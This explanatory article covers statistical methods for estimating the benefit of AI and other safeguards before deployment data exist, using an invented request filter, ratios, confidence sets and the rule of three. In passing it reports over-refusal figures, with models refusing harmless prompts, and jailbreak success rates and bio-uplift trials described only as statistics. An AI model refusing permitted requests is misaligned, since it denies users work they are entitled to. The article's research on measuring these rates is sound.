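# Using Assumed Numbers in Safety-Benefit Estimates Before Deployment Data Exist

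## What a safety-benefit estimate is and where its numbers come from

A safety-benefit estimate is a calculation of how much harm a safeguard prevents, compared with what the safeguard costs. The safeguard may be a seat belt, a spare valve on a rocket engine, or software that refuses certain requests to a chatbot. The benefit is the harm expected without the safeguard (the baseline) minus the harm expected with it. If benefit and cost are in the same unit, usually money, a reader can compare them by subtraction or division.

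After a safeguard has been in use for some years, much of the estimate can be made by counting. Before then, there are no deployment data, meaning observations of the system or safeguard in real use, so whoever makes the estimate has to use something else. Often that is an assumed value, a number chosen without measuring it. The result of a multiplication looks the same whether its inputs came from a laboratory or a guess, so it is important to know where each number came from.

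### Expected harm

Risk analysts commonly calculate expected harm by multiplying how often an event occurs that could start a chain of further events, how likely that chain is to run to completion, and how much damage follows if it does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier form of the idea from Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

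Touzet and colleagues also warn that a test score is an input to such a model, not its output. A filter that catches 80% of dangerous requests in testing prevents no harm in use if nobody sends such requests.

The choice of baseline changes what the subtraction measures. Murray and colleagues use a world without AI models as their baseline because they want to know how much risk the models add. For a safeguard, the natural baseline is the same system with the safeguard switched off. A filter can greatly reduce risk relative to that baseline even if the filtered system still leaves the world riskier than it was before the system was built.

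### An invented filter

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant and is considering a filter that screens each request before the assistant answers. Every value in the table is invented and round so that readers can do the sums in their heads.

| Symbol | Input | Invented value | Could anyone test it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Requests that would lead to harm if answered | 10 per million | No |
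| e | Share of those requests that the filter stops | 80% | Yes |
| H | Harm from one such answer | $10,000 | No |
| f | Share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks | 1% | Yes |
| v | Cost of one wrong block | $2 | Largely not |

Take a million requests. Without the filter, 10 harmful answers at $10,000 each come to $100,000 of expected harm. The filter stops 8 of the 10, so the benefit is $80,000. Nearly all of the million requests are harmless, and the filter refuses 1% of them, about 10,000. At $2 each these wrong blocks cost $20,000. For N requests:

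benefit = N × p × e × H

cost = N × (1 − p) × f × v

Benefit divided by cost is 4, and benefit minus cost is $60,000. The model omits the cost of building and running the filter, and it assumes that a person whose request the filter blocks does not get the same answer elsewhere.

### Why the data are missing when the decision falls due

The simplest reason is that the system is new. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on actual harm directly attributable to AI use. They add that evidence from red-teaming (experts deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) applies only to the model tested and soon goes out of date.

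Data from an earlier model can sometimes substitute for deployment data on a new one. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted the misbehaviour in those replies to forecast how often it would occur after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in later use. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for a behaviour called "calculator hacking", where they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. This is probably near the best that pre-release evidence can offer at present, and the method requires logs from an earlier model. It also counts only what the model writes, while p in the filter example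 depends on whether anyone is harmed afterwards.

Harm may also be too rare to show up in a trial. If 10 requests in a million would lead to harm, a trial of 100,000 requests will contain one of them on average, and has a more than one-in-three chance of containing none. Murray and colleagues give a more extreme example from aviation. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would have to fly for 114,155 years to log that many hours. A trial without harm puts an upper limit on how common the harm can be, but doesn't show where below that limit the true rate lies.

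The safeguard also changes what is being counted, and waiting longer does not fix this problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. A lender has repayment records only for the loans its officers approved. It can use them to check whether a new scoring system would have been right to refuse some of those loans, but not whether the system would have been right to grant loans the officers refused, because those loans were never made. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

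A filter produces the same gap. Once it is running, the company sees the 2 harmful answers per million that got through but has no outcomes for the requests the filter blocked. D'Amour explains how to put limits on such a gap by assuming first that every unobserved case would have gone badly, then that none would have. With about 10,000 blocked requests at $10,000 each, the invented filter's benefit could be anywhere from zero to roughly $100 million, based on outcome records alone. Staff could rule out most of that range by reading the blocked requests, but they would be relying on judgement about what each user would have done. Letting a random sample of requests past the filter would give better evidence, but it would also let some of the harm happen.

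### Four kinds of input

An author can fill in the formula with four kinds of number. A *measured* value comes from observing the quantity itself, with a stated sample and error. A *transferred* value is a measurement from another setting that the author applies to this one. An *elicited* value comes from asking experts, using a stated procedure. An *assumed* value is the author's own choice and isn't based on a measurement.

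The stated procedure separates the third kind from the fourth. Murray and colleagues have each expert estimate alone, then let the group discuss, then collect second estimates and combine those. They ask each expert for a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies within that range. To check their review process, they sent twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one reviewer and three false numbers, and it tested whether he could spot wrong values, which is easier than supplying the right ones.

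Most formulas mix these kinds of numbers. For example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates what a chatbot platform might owe each year for copyright violations that come from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its refusals. One input comes from HarmBench, a public test of how often models comply with harmful requests, and another comes from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The paper rounds each factor to a whole or half power of ten.

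| Factor | Value | Where it comes from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 10^6.5 | A platform with 1,000 daily users sending 10 queries each | Assumed |
| Share of queries that are copyright jailbreaks | 10^−2 | Jailbreak patterns in 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat queries | Transferred, with an assumption inside |
| Chance that the model gives in | 10^−2 | 0.6% for the model GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench | Measured, in a test |
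| Chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or payment | 10^−3 | 3,944 US court cases a year against some 2 million takedown notices | Transferred |
| Loss per case | $10^4.5 | 202 US damages awards, 2011–2020 | Transferred |

The product of the five factors is about $10,000 a year. Only one of the factors comes from testing a model. The second row uses WildChat data on how common jailbreaks are, but the formula requires the share of queries that are jailbreaks *and* concern copyright, and no reliable figure for that exists. Using the WildChat figure assumes that every jailbreak is about copyright. The paper acknowledges this and notes that the error could also be in the other direction, since people can ask for copyrighted text without a jailbreak.

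This imbalance looks typical for AI. The same paper surveyed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the proportion of yes-or-no outcomes as their main or only metric. Such a benchmark supplies a failure rate, but the frequency of the requests and the size of the harm have to come from other sources.

### What a test can settle

In the filter example, e and f are the inputs a company could test before release. *CT0* (2026) reports such a test on a fast classifier that screens requests. On 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless. With a lower alarm threshold, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. Because a single setting changes both e and f, an estimate that takes them from different settings describes a filter that does not exist. The two false-alarm rates are also based on only 14 and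 34 wrongly flagged requests, respectively. If the true rate were 1%, as in the invented example, 210 harmless requests would yield about two wrong flags, too few to tell 1% from 2%.

A bigger sample would not settle *which* harmless requests to test. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, measured how often models with no filter in front of them refuse harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 2 of 100 neutral instructions and 12 of 100 prompts that sound harmful but are not. When the researchers attached a blank image to every request, it still refused 2 of the neutral instructions, but refusals of the harmful-sounding prompts rose to 63. How often a model wrongly refuses therefore depends on how many users ask about topics such as privacy or self-harm, and on whether they attach a picture. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) similarly found that, for classifiers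 that read a model's internal activity, low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

Whether a value counts as measured depends partly on how the author uses it. A false-alarm rate measured on a test set becomes a transferred value when it is used in an estimate for next year's users, and the author should then give some reason to think that the two groups are alike.

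Such a test can't measure p, because the people who build the test set choose how many harmful requests go into it. *CT0* also reports results for a slower, two-stage version of its screen. On that test set, 98.4% of the requests it flagged were harmful, but the set held almost ten harmful requests for each harmless one. In the invented example, the filter makes 8 correct blocks and 10,000 wrong ones, so about one block in 1,250 is correct. Under the assumed dollar values, the filter's benefits are still well above its costs.

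Testing can't measure H either, but for a different reason. A test ends with the model's answer, and the damage happens later, to someone else. Past cases are of limited help because the amounts vary so widely. In the copyright data, awards two standard deviations below and above the middle (on a logarithmic scale) were $345 and $2.9 million. To estimate v, a company could run a pilot and count how many refused users rephrase their request or give up, but the value of the lost answer to them would still be mostly a judgement.

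### Three uses of an assumed value

People put assumed values into estimates for different purposes, and the purpose decides how good the value has to be.

One purpose of assumed numbers is to show how a calculation works. Both the filter table and the copyright estimate use them this way, and the copyright paper describes its estimate as a demonstration of structure, not a deployment-ready figure. The values only need to be easy to follow and not absurd. Nobody has to justify $10,000 as the harm from a bad answer, because the reader would learn the same method from $7,000.

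An author can also leave one input open and solve for the value at which the benefit equals the cost. With the other four values as in the table, the filter breaks even when p is 2.5 per million. A company with good grounds to think that p is well above that can go ahead without knowing its exact value. The decision then depends on how sound those grounds are and on whether the four fixed values are right.

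Forecasting is the most demanding use. Murray and colleagues want their models to support claims of the form "there is an X% probability that annual cyber damage exceeds $Y" because observed losses can contradict such claims. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, the model needs to be re-examined. Williams and colleagues froze their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the figures from real use, and the comparison revealed a 21-fold error. A value used in a forecast needs evidence that it is close to the truth, a statement of how far off it might be, and a way to check it afterwards.

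A number offered for the first use has none of these, and quoting the result does not supply them. If p in the table is changed from 10 per million to 1 per million, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.4. Both versions illustrate the method equally well, but as forecasts they lead to opposite decisions about the filter, and the arithmetic does not show which one to believe.

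## How a safety ratio is built and where it misleads

The figure of 4 for the invented filter is a safety ratio, a safety measure calculated by dividing one quantity by another. Ratios are popular because they have no units and are easy to compare. But reporting only the ratio leaves out how large the two quantities were, which leads to several errors.

### Three common forms

A *benefit-cost ratio* is the value of the prevented harm divided by the cost of preventing it. A ratio above 1 means the safeguard is worth more than it costs. The US Department of Transportation's guide for grant applicants, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), works through an invented $50 million rail project at a level crossing where seven people had died in ten years. The guide assumes that separating the road from the track prevents all such deaths and values each one at $13.7 million, which gives $9.59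 million a year. Shorter waits for drivers add about $0.4 million a year. The guide gives later amounts less weight, discounting them at 7% a year. This brings ten years of benefits to about $57 million and the construction cost to about $41 million, for a ratio of 1.4.

A *risk ratio* is the risk with something in place divided by the risk without it. The invented filter lets through 2 harmful answers per million requests instead of 10, so its risk ratio is 0.2.

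The *uplift ratio* is a newer measure of how much an AI model adds to people's ability to do harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as U = performance with AI / performance without AI. The people without AI still have web search and other ordinary tools, so U measures what the model adds to those. A U of 1 means that the model does not help, and a U of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. If performance is the share of people who succeed, U is a risk ratio in which the "risk" is success at a harmful task.

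| Ratio | Formula | For the invented filter | What cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio | benefit / cost | $80,000 / $20,000 = 4 | Number of requests |
| Risk ratio | risk with safeguard / risk without | 2 / 10 = 0.2 | Number of requests, p and H |
| Uplift ratio | performance with AI / performance without | Does not apply | Unit of performance |

### What drops out of the filter's ratio

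Dividing the filter's benefit by its cost gives

R = (N × p × e × H) / (N × (1 − p) × f × v) ≈ p·e·H / (f·v)

The number of requests, N, appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The factor 1 − p is 0.99999, so it makes no practical difference. With the invented values, each request has an expected benefit of 8 cents and an expected cost of 2 cents.

R is therefore 4 whether the assistant handles a thousand requests or a billion, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is. The net benefit is 6 cents per request, or $60 for a thousand requests, $60,000 for a million and $60 million for a billion. The number of requests matters when there is a fixed cost. If building the filter cost $100,000, an expense the example leaves out, the company would lose money at a million requests and gain nearly $60 million at a billion.

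In the risk ratio, N, p and H all cancel, leaving 1 − e, or 0.2. The company can measure e in a test, so it can state this ratio before release without knowing how common or severe the harm is. But a filter against a harm that almost never happens can have the same ratio.

The author also has to choose which outcome to count. If engineers raise e from 80% to 90%, the filter stops 1.125 times as many harmful requests and lets through half as many. Both figures are correct, but "half" sounds like a much bigger improvement.

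### Small baselines

Suppose that 5% of people succeed at some dangerous task when they use an AI model. U is that success rate divided by the rate without the model, so it is 5 if 1% would have succeeded without it and 25 if only 0.2% would have. The lower baseline makes the model look five times as alarming, but it raises the number of extra successes only from 40 to 48 per thousand people who try. A model that raises success from 50% to 60% has a U of only 1.2 but adds 100 successes per thousand.

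A small trial can miss rare successes just as it can miss rare harms. If the true unaided success rate is 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that nobody in a control group of 100 people succeeds. The denominator of U is then zero, so any success in the AI group makes U infinite.

Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made a task possible for someone who could not do it before. They think such a system deserves the highest level of scrutiny. That seems right if unaided success is impossible, but zero successes in a small group don't establish this, and several of the published studies they list had between 8 and 25 people per condition. With 25 people in each group and a true success rate of 5% in both, about one trial in five would have at least one success with AI and none without, giving an infinite U for a model that does not help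 at all.

Large baselines cause the opposite problem by limiting how high U can go. Success can't exceed 100%, so U can't exceed 1 divided by the unaided rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern, which a study should be large enough to detect. If 30% of people can already do the task, U can't exceed 3.3 even if everyone succeeds with the model, so a rule that triggers at 5 would never trigger.

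The ratio can also mislead when uplift studies grade people's work instead of counting successes, as many do. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the ratio stays comparable even when it is based on subjective quality scores, but this holds only if a score of zero means a complete absence of quality. Suppose graders mark plans from 1 to 5 and the average rises from 2 to 4 with AI, so U is 2. If the same five grades were labelled 0 to 4, the averages would be 1 and 3, and U would be 3.

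In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) use numbers they present as illustrative to calculate the expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability) for a medical facility whose clinicians use AI to help find cancer in images. Expected utility is 0.40 with the AI and 0.18 without it, and they write that the AI more than doubles the benefit. But utility has no natural zero. Adding 1 to the utility of every outcome would change no decision, yet the figures would become 1.40 and 1.18, and the AI would then increase expected utility by only 19%. The difference between the two figures would still be 0.22.

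The main conclusion still holds after the change because it depends on which option has the higher utility. Including the damage to the facility when people discover that the AI led a clinician to miss a cancer lowers the utility of using the AI to 0.15, below the 0.18 for working without it.

### Where the author enters a cost

Suppose the filter also needs $10,000 of staff monitoring per million requests. An author can subtract this from the benefit, which gives a ratio of $70,000 / $20,000 = 3.5, or add it to the cost, which gives $80,000 / $30,000 = 2.67. The net benefit is $50,000 either way, but a company that only approves safeguards with a ratio above 3 would approve the filter only under the first method.

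It is possible to say exactly when this choice flatters a project. For a benefit B, a cost C and an extra cost x,

(B − x) / C > B / (C + x) exactly when B − C − x > 0

Suppose a project has benefit B, cost C and an extra cost x, all positive. The extra cost can be subtracted from the benefit, giving (B − x)/C, or added to the other costs, giving B/(C + x). Subtracting it gives the higher ratio whenever the benefits exceed all the costs. Both ratios are then above 1, so the choice of method cannot change whether a project passes a cut-off of 1. With any other cut-off, the choice can change the result, whether analysts pick a method to get the answer they want or are inconsistent without meaning to be.

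USDOT, which requires a ratio of at least 2.0 for a project to get its top rating, deals with this problem by specifying where each item goes in the ratio. Only capital costs go in the denominator. Applicants subtract net maintenance costs and any harmful side effects from the numerator. Under this rule, the filter's wrong blocks would move to the numerator as a harmful side effect, leaving only the cost of building the filter in the denominator. The filter's ratio of 4 is therefore not comparable with a ratio of 4 in a USDOT application.

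The same choice comes up in estimates for AI products. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models whether teams that respond to cyberattacks would save money by using language models. It reports the return on investment, which is usually the net gain divided by the cost, and counts the time staff spend checking the model's output and redoing failed tasks as a cost. Subtracting those hours from the time saved instead would change the size of the return but not which deployments are profitable.

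### Ranking options by their ratios

Suppose the company could install a stricter screen instead of the filter.

| Option | Benefit | Cost | Ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $80,000 | $20,000 | 4 | $60,000 |
| Stricter screen | $300,000 | $150,000 | 2 | $150,000 |

The filter has the better ratio, but if the company can afford either and can install only one, it gains $90,000 more from the stricter screen. The screen costs $130,000 more than the filter and brings $220,000 more in benefit.

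A draft of Circular A-4, the US federal government's instructions for analysing regulations, addressed this mistake with a warning that benefit-cost ratios are not meaningful indicators of net benefits. In *Advice on Guidance: Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4, Regulatory Analysis*, a reviewer who teaches the subject endorsed the warning as a point they like to emphasise in class.

Ranking by ratio is correct in one common situation, when the budget is fixed and the company can repeat the cheaper option, for example by putting the same filter on several products. Spending $150,000 on filters would then bring $600,000 of benefit, compared with $300,000 from the stricter screen. This does not apply to two screens for the same product, because the company would use only one of them.

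### A denominator that may be zero

So far the numerator and denominator have been exact. In practice the denominator is often an estimate, and the data may not be enough to show that it differs from zero. Dividing by a number close to zero can give a result of almost any size, so the error in the ratio may have no limit.

The statistician E. C. Fieller worked out the consequences in papers published between 1932 and 1954. His method gives a confidence set for the ratio, meaning all the values that the data do not rule out at a chosen level, such as 95%. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, sets out the derivation. Call the measured numerator y and the measured denominator x, and let ρ be a candidate for the true ratio. If ρ is right, y − ρx should be zero apart from measurement error. Dividing it by its standard error (the typical size of that measurement error) gives

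T = (y − ρx) / √(s_y² − 2ρ·s_xy + ρ²·s_x²)

Here s_y and s_x are the standard errors of the numerator and denominator, and s_xy is their covariance, which measures how much the two errors vary together. For large samples, the 95% confidence set contains every ρ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The ratio is one average divided by another, not an average of many ratios.

von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, explain the possible results with a drawing. Plot the denominator along the horizontal axis and the numerator up the vertical axis. The estimate is a point, and the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Now draw an ellipse around the point to represent the uncertainty. The confidence set contains the slopes of all the lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse.

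If the ellipse does not touch the vertical axis, the slopes form an ordinary interval. If it crosses the vertical axis, some lines are vertical or nearly so, and the slopes are unbounded in both directions. The set then contains every number except those in one gap. If the ellipse covers the origin, every line crosses it, so the data are consistent with any ratio.

The filter can illustrate the first two results. Suppose a study measured a benefit of $80,000, with a standard error of $10,000, and a cost of $20,000, and the errors in the two measurements were independent.

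| Standard error of the cost | 95% confidence set for the ratio | 95% interval for the net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2.5 to 8.1 | $38,000 to $82,000 |
| $12,000 | 1.7 and above, or −22.6 and below | $29,000 to $91,000 |

In the second row, the cost is only 1.67 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with a filter that costs nothing or saves money. A saving makes the ratio negative, although a filter that saves money is better than a free one. An author who is sure that the cost cannot be negative may drop the negative values and report that the ratio is at least 1.7, with no upper limit. The interval for the net benefit is only moderately wider than in the first row and is entirely above zero.

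Many researchers use methods that always give a finite interval for a ratio, because an infinite one looks like a mistake. Franz describes proofs by several statisticians that any such method can miss its intended confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. An interval labelled 95% might contain the true ratio far less often than that. The same problem arises if researchers publish a ratio only when its interval is finite.

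One way around this is to know in advance that the denominator's true value is above some positive limit. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that valid finite intervals are then possible, up to a certain confidence level. Before deployment, that limit may itself be an assumed value, in which case the interval's validity depends on the assumption.

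### A measured ratio can also be weak

An uplift ratio from a randomized trial is better supported than one from assumed values, but it may still leave the main question open. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of this kind so far. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests.

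The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Measure | Ratio, AI to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed (4 of 77 against 5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from a statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A "typical" task of this kind, from the same model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

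In the first row, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, a ratio of 0.79. That ratio is based on nine successes in total. Two more in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18, and someone reading only the ratio would have concluded that the models helped rather than hindered.

The 1.42 in the last row is a model's prediction for people and a task that were not in the trial, so it would be wrong to quote it as the trial's result for the main outcome. Hong and colleagues fitted the model after the trial because there were so few successes. It pools the evidence from all five tasks, and the AI group had the higher success rate in four of them. The model can therefore give a ratio above 1 for the three core tasks even though the observed ratio is below 1. The first and last intervals both have an upper limit of 2.62, but they come from separate calculations.

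All three intervals include 1, so the trial does not show whether the models helped people finish. It is more informative about large effects, because every interval in the table lies well below a U of 5, the level of concern in the example from Vaccaro and colleagues. That conclusion applies only to novices, these tasks and the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

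The trial had low statistical power partly because the researchers assumed too high a baseline success rate. When choosing the sample size, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%, which were also too high. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

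In absolute terms, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower. Newcombe's method, a standard way of comparing two percentages, gives a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. So few people succeeded in either group that even a ratio of up to 2.62 would mean only a modest number of additional successes, although the ratio alone might suggest that the models could have made a great difference.

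### When a ratio is worth reporting

One advantage of ratios, Vaccaro and colleagues point out, is that people can compare them across tasks with different units, such as the percentage of correct answers and the number of items completed per minute. A ratio can also let an author avoid putting a dollar value on the harm. The invented filter costs $20,000 and prevents 8 harmful answers, so it costs $2,500 per harmful answer prevented. A reader who thinks $10,000 is a poor guess for H can compare the $2,500 with their own figure.

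Errors that change both sides of the ratio by the same factor also cancel. If a laboratory's strict test misses half of the true successes in each group, both measured success rates halve and U stays the same, but the absolute difference halves too. If the company expects a million requests and gets 700,000, the filter's ratio is still 4, but the net benefit falls from $60,000 to $42,000. The covariance term in Fieller's formula accounts for errors that are only partly shared. For example, if benefit and cost are each uncertain by 20%, the usual approximation gives an uncertainty of 28% in the ratio when the errors are independent and 9% when their correlation is 0.9.

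Errors cancel in a ratio only when they multiply both quantities by the same factor. Suppose a faulty test adds one percentage point of false successes to each group. Rates of 5% and 0.2% become 6% and 1.2%, and the ratio U falls from 25 to 5, while the difference stays at 4.8 points. The filter's inputs don't cancel much either, apart from the number of requests. Since p, e and H are in the numerator of R and f and v are in the denominator, an error in any of them directly changes R.

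The figure that should accompany the ratio depends on the decision. For choosing between alternatives, or deciding whether a safeguard is worth a fixed cost, it should be the net benefit. For a claim about uplift, it should be the two success rates and their difference, with intervals, because a U of 5 could mean that success rose from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%. Vaccaro and colleagues ask AI developers to publish the scores of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, as well as the ratio.

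## Choosing values before there is deployment data

Tests before release can give the company only two of the five inputs for the filter, its catch rate (e) and its rate of wrong blocks (f). The company needs another source for the other three. Authors usually borrow a value from a similar setting, run tests, combine tests with a simulation, or ask experts. Some critics argue that none of these methods can work for certain quantities, and that authors should give no number for them.

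### Borrowing a value from a similar setting

To transfer a value, an author first picks a reference class, the past cases that will stand in for the new one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use car insurance as an example in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate a driver's accident risk from all drivers in the same city, or only from those of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of past data might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. A narrower class resembles the driver more closely but contains fewer accidents, so there is no single correct class.

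The choice can matter much more for a new product. Suppose the company that makes the invented filter also sells an office assistant, where its staff found 2 harmful requests per million, and another company has reported 40 per million for a public chatbot with anonymous accounts. With the table's other values, the filter's ratio is 0.8 if p comes from the office assistant and 16 if it comes from the chatbot.

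The next step is to adjust for known differences. If the company expects 90% of requests to come from office customers and 10% from anonymous ones, it can weight the two rates accordingly:

p = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 per million

The ratio is then 2.3. This corrects only for the type of customer, so the author also has to state what still differs. For example, the other company may have a broader definition of "harmful", or the new assistant may be able to do things that neither older product could.

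Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019), in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, went through the same steps with real data. They estimated how many cyclists and pedestrians the EU could save with cars that brake or steer by themselves to avoid a collision. Their detailed crash records came from Germany, so they sorted the casualties in the German and EU records into groups by age and by features of the crash, such as whether it happened in a town. They then divided the EU count for each group by the German count. One cyclist aged 55 or under who died in the German data stands for 522 in the EU data, and one older cyclist who died outside a town stands for 948. A single factor for everyone would have given the second group too little weight. Kovaceva and colleagues acknowledge that these variables may not capture every difference between countries.

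The researchers estimated that one version of the braking system could prevent up to 1,840 deaths a year if every car had it and it was always on. They then assumed that 20% of cars would have the system and that it would be switched on in 82% of those, which reduced the estimate to about 300. The 82% came from studies in the same research project. The 20% was an example value, and they note that airbags took ten years to reach that share of cars and 15 years to reach 50%. At 50%, the system would prevent about 750 deaths a year, so anyone who quotes the 300 should also state the 20% assumption.

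Authors who transfer values tend to choose the setting with the best data, which may not be the most similar one. That choice is often reasonable, but the estimate should include values from at least one other plausible setting to show how much the choice matters.

### What a run of clean tests can show

If no similar setting exists, a company can test the system itself. When failures are rare, the tests will probably find none, and there is a simple way to work out what that result implies about the failure rate.

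Suppose a system fails in a fraction q of trials and the trials are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that all n trials go well is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the q at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is approximately −q, so

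q ≈ 3/n

If 300 tests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1%. Halving that bound takes twice as many tests, again with no failures. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

Suppose the company lets 100,000 requests through without the filter and finds no harm. By the rule of three, p is at most 30 per million, so the filter's ratio could be anything from 0 to 12. The company would need about 1.2 million requests with no harm to bring the bound down to 2.5 per million, the value at which the filter breaks even.

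The rule fails if the trials are not independent. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 30 prompts, a model that handles one version of a prompt well will probably handle the other nine too. The 300 results may then provide little more information than 30 independent results, and 30 tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

### How far an automated car has to drive

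*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research institute RAND, applies the exact version of this calculation to automated cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

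That result would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are safer takes much longer, because it requires distinguishing two rates that may be close together.

| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
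| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars are 20% safer and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company accepts a 50% chance, 5 billion miles are enough to detect the difference in deaths. If the cars are only 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would take 215 billion miles. The human rate, which was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, also changes while the test runs.

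Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, its death rate could have been as high as 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate. So few miles provide almost no information about the death rate, so this high bound does not suggest that the cars were dangerous. Fleets have driven much further since then, but a company with a new design still starts with few miles.

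A company can measure a crash rate much sooner than a death rate, and it could estimate the death rate from the crash rate by using the ratio for human drivers, about 174 reported crashes per death. This ratio is a transferred value, and it may not hold for automated cars, because severe crashes may make up a larger or smaller share of their crashes.

One objection to the whole calculation is that it ignores what developers know about the car before its first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list about system safety, points out that developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, which give them some confidence from the start. The confidence they can have after safe driving depends heavily on how much they had before it.

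Suppose an engineer thinks that a system's failure rate is either 1% or 0.1%. The chance of it passing 300 tests without a failure is 5% if the rate is 1% and 74% if the rate is 0.1%. If she thought both rates equally likely before the system passed those tests, she should now be 94% sure of the lower one. If she gave the lower rate only a 10% chance beforehand, she should now be 63% sure. Including earlier evidence is reasonable, but the result then depends partly on her starting belief, which may itself be an assumed value.

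### Why a test rate is not a rate in use

The upper bound from a clean run applies only to conditions like those in the test. Thomas (2016) made this point about the RAND figures in another mailing-list message, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. The test cars have to meet the same conditions as human drivers, and as often. A million miles on dry suburban roads can't be compared with a national crash rate that includes snow.

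For an AI model, the conditions are mostly the requests it receives. Its failure rate in use is the average of its failure rates on each kind of request, weighted by how common each kind is. A test usually has a different mix of requests from real use. Suppose model A fails on 2% of jailbreak prompts and never on ordinary ones, while model B fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and never on jailbreaks. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models fail 1% of the time. If only 1% of requests in real use are jailbreaks, A fails on 0.02% of requests and B on 1.98%, or 99 times as often.

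*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports a similar effect with real figures. Systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk when test failure rates were combined with estimates of how common such requests are. The paper recommends that researchers call a test result an "observed frequency" and not a probability. Drawing the test cases from past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, avoids part of the problem because the mix of cases is then close to the real one.

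Users also react to what the system does. A test normally tries each prompt once, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Running 300 tests without a failure can rule out only failure rates above 1% per prompt, so most determined attackers could still succeed.

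### Combining simulation with tests

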